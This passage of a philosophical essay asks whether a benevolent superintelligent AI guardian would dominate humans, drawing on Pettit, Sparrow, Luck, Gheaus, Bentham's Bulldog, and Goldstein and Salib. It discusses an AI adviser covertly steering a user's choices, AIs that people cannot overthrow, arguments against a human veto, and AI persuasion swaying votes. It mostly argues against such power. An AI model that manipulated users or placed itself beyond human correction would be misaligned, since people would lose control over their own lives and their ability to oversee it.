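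Governments also interfere in people's lives, but Pettit thinks they can do so without dominating anyone, as long as people can effectively contest decisions that ignore their interests or ideas. That takes independent courts and media, reliable information and the right to protest, as well as elections. Suppose a government closes a small town's hospital. If the residents had an equal share in controlling who decides and how, they can regard the closure as bad luck. Otherwise they have reason to suspect that someone in power didn't care about them. A superior mind might close the same hospital for better reasons, but the residents would have no control over that mind.

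Pettit also proposes an eyeball test for relations between individuals. Free people can look each other in the eye "without good reason for fear or deference" that comes from unequal power to interfere. The test depends on whether people have such a reason, not on whether they feel afraid or deferential. This matters for a superior mind because a good enough persuader could put everyone at ease. The schoolteacher trusted her adviser completely and still failed the test. Respecting someone's knowledge is compatible with passing it, so a patient may defer to her surgeon about arteries and still look him in the eye, because he can't operate unless she agrees.

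### The pets of a kind owner

A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that if computers took control, people would "survive at their sufferance" and might be kept as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said he would be happy with life as a family pet. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that nobody should be happy with such a life, however kind the owner.

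Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow and sets out the argument in premises. Slightly condensed, it goes like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

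Someone might reject premise 4 because a friendly AI would interfere only when doing so was good for people. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. A more promising idea is for the AI to ask people what they want and then do it, like a civil service. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit, but that consulting people isn't enough. Citizens who reject a government's reasons can stop it, ultimately by overthrowing it. People worry about making superintelligence friendly because they don't expect to be able to stop it, so it would consult them only for as long as it chose to.

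Sparrow also expects people to start behaving like pets. Dogs and cats work to please their owners, and people might try to please the AI in case it turned on them. This seems less certain, because the fear might fade after a generation or two if the AI really were as reliable as its supporters hope. The argument would still hold, because a slave still has a master even after he stops worrying about him.

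Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider doing AI research at all if it might really lead to superintelligence. Luck illustrates the stakes with an analogy to flying. Most people will board a plane despite a small chance of a crash, but they would stay at home without asking about the odds if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived. Similarly, if life as a pet is bad but is still the best outcome available, nobody needs to calculate how likely the worse outcomes are.

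### The same argument about God

Luck then puts God in place of the AI. This God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and need not belong to any particular religion. Nor does God ever have to intervene in the world, since being able to is enough. Each of Sparrow's points seems to apply. God's goodness doesn't remove God's power, and people could not overthrow God even if God consulted them about everything. They also could not look God in the eye as equals. Anyone Sparrow convinces should therefore hope that no such God exists.

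Some people hope that there is no God, not even a good one, and they can accept every premise of the argument against a benevolent guardian beyond anyone's control. People who would welcome a good God, including some who don't believe in one, have to reject at least one of those premises.

Luck suggests giving up premise 1, because people should want optimal freedom instead of as much as possible. In one example, a friendly AI helps people transform themselves, and over time they become decadent and afraid of losing their luxuries. They decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might ever threaten them. In one future, the AI is unable to act against human interests, and they go ahead. In another, it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI in it dominates people. On this view, people should want an AI that never acts against their interests for the wrong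 reasons. It would leave them as much freedom as it could, and weigh the good of each intervention against the freedom lost. It would stop a parent who burned a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolded a child a little too harshly.

These examples all involve harm to someone else. Even Mill allowed society to use force to prevent such harm, so they show at most that people need not be free to wipe out aliens. They don't support letting an AI steer a schoolteacher away from flying. Luck is also not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold this power, and people would have no obvious way to find out whether it was.

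Sparrow could instead weaken premise 2, so that domination is a reason against wanting something but not a decisive one. God's perfect goodness might then outweigh the loss of freedom, while an AI's much less certain goodness might not. Sparrow already allows that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Weakening the premise seems the most sensible position, but it makes domination one drawback among others, so people would still have to ask how likely an AI is to be good.

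Sparrow wouldn't gain much by pointing out that people would build the AI, whereas nobody builds God. That difference affects who is responsible, but the argument is about what people should want to exist.

### A mind that could not want to do harm

Developers might try to make premise 4 false by building an AI that could never want to act against people. Sparrow wonders whether an AI with such limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck replies that most people couldn't form a real desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Luck's reply seems right, but Sparrow also raises stronger, practical doubts. People may be unable to impose such limits on a superintelligence, and if they succeeded, they would also make its idea of human interests permanent, including any mistakes.

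Whether a superior mind would dominate people depends on what stops it from interfering with them. According to Simpson, Pettit thinks that neither goodwill nor moral conviction is enough, because people can lose their goodwill or act against their convictions. There must be an outside check, or an inner one that leaves the person unable to interfere, as a phobia can. A doorkeeper who merely thinks it wrong to shut people out still has power over who goes through, unlike one whose phobia of doors means he could never touch one.

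But being unable to want harm doesn't stop a guardian from steering people. The schoolteacher's adviser meant her no harm when it arranged her page. To leave her free, it would have to be unable to steer her without her agreement, and unable to want to remove that limit from its own code. Such an AI could still tell her everything it knew about aviation, but it would no longer be her guardian.

Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, describes republican theory as holding that people are unfree if they face a risk of arbitrary interference. Pettit also says that domination varies with how much the stronger party likes to interfere. On either account, an AI that hated to interfere might leave people nearly free. But small risks add up under a guardian that stays in power indefinitely. A 0.1% chance each year of its values going wrong would add up to about 5% over fifty years and 63%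 over a thousand.

Simpson thinks that Pettit's demand for an outside check would mean nobody has ever been free. Suppose a slave has three kind masters, and it would take two of them to overpower him. He does as he likes only because no two of them decide to stop him. Everyone who lives among other people is in roughly this position, since a few neighbours could always gang up on them. Simpson concludes that other people's goodwill must count, so freedom depends partly on virtue.

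An advocate of a parental AI could argue that if people are free even though they rely on their neighbours' decency, perhaps they could also be free while relying on an AI's. But neighbours are vulnerable to one another, and anyone who wants to form a gang has to find willing members and may meet resistance from everybody else. A superior mind would need no accomplices and would have little to fear from human resistance.

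### Children and minimal domination

Parents have great power over small children, and hardly anyone thinks children would be better off without it. This is a problem for a theory that objects to unchecked power even when the person holding it is kind. Pettit mostly avoids the problem by asking only that a free society give free status to its able-minded adults. Gheaus's *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2020) addresses it directly.

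Small children can't control the power adults have over them, so Gheaus instead says that adults dominate a child if they can go against the child's interests with impunity. These interests include food, safety and affection, as well as becoming autonomous and making the choices the child is already old enough to make. Even excellent parents dominate their children by this standard. A mother can dismiss the nanny her son loves, or move him away from all his friends, for reasons that have nothing to do with him.

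Gheaus doesn't think anyone could completely remove parents' dominating power over their children. Parents make too many decisions a day to weigh most of them, and they sometimes choose a family outing because they want to go themselves. Checking everything they did would ruin the intimacy that children need. Gheaus therefore accepts, with regret, that children are better off with someone who has some dominating power over them.

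Luck cites parents' power over their children as an ordinary case in which people accept domination, while noting that children are vulnerable in ways adults aren't. The case does show that a republican can accept some domination for the sake of something more important. But Gheaus wants to reduce parents' domination to the least that children need, mainly by ending parents' monopoly on care. Under this proposal, parents could not keep other decent adults out of a child's life except for the child's own sake. Every child would go to good day care, and might also have a non-religious godparent whom her parents couldn't dismiss. If things went badly at home, she could turn to one of these adults, which would give her a way to contest her parents' decisions. She would also make more of her own choices as she grew.

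Some of this could work for adults under an AI. Several companies might offer AIs, with none able to shut out the others or cut people off from their human friends. But a second AI would help little if it shared the first one's blind spots. Gheaus also thinks domination is worse for children because they can move between carers but can't live without one, whereas adults can leave most relationships. An adult who could change AIs but never live without one would be in the child's position. A child's choices can also grow over time because she starts with few, but the schoolteacher already makes all of hers, so an AI could hand them over gradually only if it had first taken them away.

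The reason for accepting a parent's power also mostly doesn't apply to an AI guardian of adults. Nobody can bring up a toddler without some unchecked power over her, but an AI can give an adult explanations, warnings and company without any such power. An advocate might say the AI needs unchecked power for something else, such as preventing an engineered pandemic. In that case it should have only as much power as the task requires, which wouldn't include a say in who becomes a pilot.

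Even if a benevolent AI always served adults' interests, that would not show that it doesn't dominate them. Gheaus uses interests as the test of domination for people who lack the authority to decide how others treat them. Applying this test to ordinary adults would assume that they are like children, which is what an advocate of AI guardianship has to prove.

### Letting better minds decide

Two Cambridge philosophers, Price and Vold, come close to saying that there is no safe alternative to such a guardian. They argue that people behave badly by their own standards, especially towards strangers, so a powerful AI that copied them would be dangerous. To be safe, it should be ethically better than people as well as cleverer. Price and Vold infer that if people give machines general intelligence, they will have to "give them moral authority, too".

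Losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as when countries banned slavery and child labour. But under a benevolent guardian that no one controls, people might end up in "a well-curated moral zoo" without ever noticing the limits on their freedom.

Better ethics alone do not justify giving a superior mind authority over people. An honest accountant will refuse to help her client cheat on his taxes, and she can do so without any power to run his life. Safety requires a similar firmness from an AI.

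Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, is much keener on the idea. The pseudonymous blogger wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation, but it doesn't give Forethought's position. The essay argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people, as well as cleverer and quicker, and should then make most high-stakes decisions. It adds that there should first be strong evidence that they aren't scheming, are good at philosophy and will revise their values for good reasons. They should also have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company.

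The main worry behind the case for a guardian is moral error. Past societies did terrible things without noticing, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future minds to be digital. If people treated conscious machines as they have often treated outsiders, the suffering could be greater than any in history. This is the best part of the case, but it is again about protecting others. It might justify stopping people from tormenting digital minds, but it doesn't justify steering their own careers.

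Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that people would lose their say by comparing handing decisions to AIs with representative democracy, where voters already let others decide. Nobody asks an uninformed public to vote on which cancer treatments to develop. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that a deal might leave humans in charge of the solar system while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. This would answer much of the objection if people could enforce the deal. The comparison with democracy is a weaker reply, because voters can dismiss a representative and patients can refuse a treatment.

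If the handoff comes early, Bentham's Bulldog would ideally like a legal process through which humans could take power back, which might pass Pettit's test of contestation. But the essay argues against a human veto, since giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve his play. It adds that the most valuable corrections will probably be the ones people resist most, such as those about wild animal suffering. People would then be most likely to take power back just when the AI was doing what they had appointed it to do. The AI would have the final say only if they couldn't actually take power back, in which case it would dominate them.

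The chess example also assumes that everyone agrees on the aim. Carlsen knows better than a beginner how to win, but that doesn't settle whether she should spend her evenings playing chess.

### Keeping elections and markets

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, August 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion without relying on Pettit's idea of freedom. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets under democratic government will probably produce better results than the alternatives, even in a far future full of advanced AI. They think people who fear for that future repeat the mistake of Marx, who saw real problems in early industry and predicted a crisis but didn't foresee how liberal institutions would adapt.

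One argument is that a central planner, however intelligent, can't collect all the information about what people want in advance, because some of it may not exist until they have to choose. A baker, for example, may not know how much she wants a bigger oven until she sees the price. A superior mind that could predict her choices perfectly would weaken this argument, but it would have to be very good at predicting millions of people who were also reacting to one another.

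The argument from error is more relevant to guardians. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more in the future, because there will be more uncertainty and a bad ruler might live for a very long time.

Goldstein and Salib consider what should happen if an AI thinks hard on humanity's behalf and reaches conclusions that people reject. Either society has to obey, or the AI argues for its proposals in public with no special power to impose them. They call this second option the liberal one, and admit that the AI might not persuade many people. They are also wary of AI voters, because anyone who could afford the computers might make millions of copies that shared their politics. A constitution might therefore have to cap AIs' share of the vote or limit how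 fast they multiply. Bentham's Bulldog would welcome political rights for AIs, partly because there would be so many AI voters that they would end up making nearly all the decisions.

An argument for liberal institutions based on their results could still favour a guardian that was good enough. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group of good people who seize power and have a 20% chance of creating a future worth half as much as the best possible one. If failure is worth nothing, the attempt is worth 10% of the best future on average, while the liberal path is certain to reach 45%. Seizing power would become the better choice if its chance of success rose above 90%. They reply that nobody can base policy on the assumption of a perfect AI ruler. This is a good reason not to appoint one now, but it doesn't apply to a guardian that has somehow proved reliable, against which only an objection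 like Pettit's would work.

Elections would also protect people better against failures they can see, such as a hospital closing, than against those they can't. The schoolteacher couldn't see what her adviser had done to her page, so she would have had no reason to vote against it. An AI that argued its case in public would have a similar advantage. Much weaker AIs have already changed people's political opinions in short conversations. A superior mind might therefore win every vote it cared about without any formal power, unless people limited how much it could campaign, as some countries limit candidates' spending.
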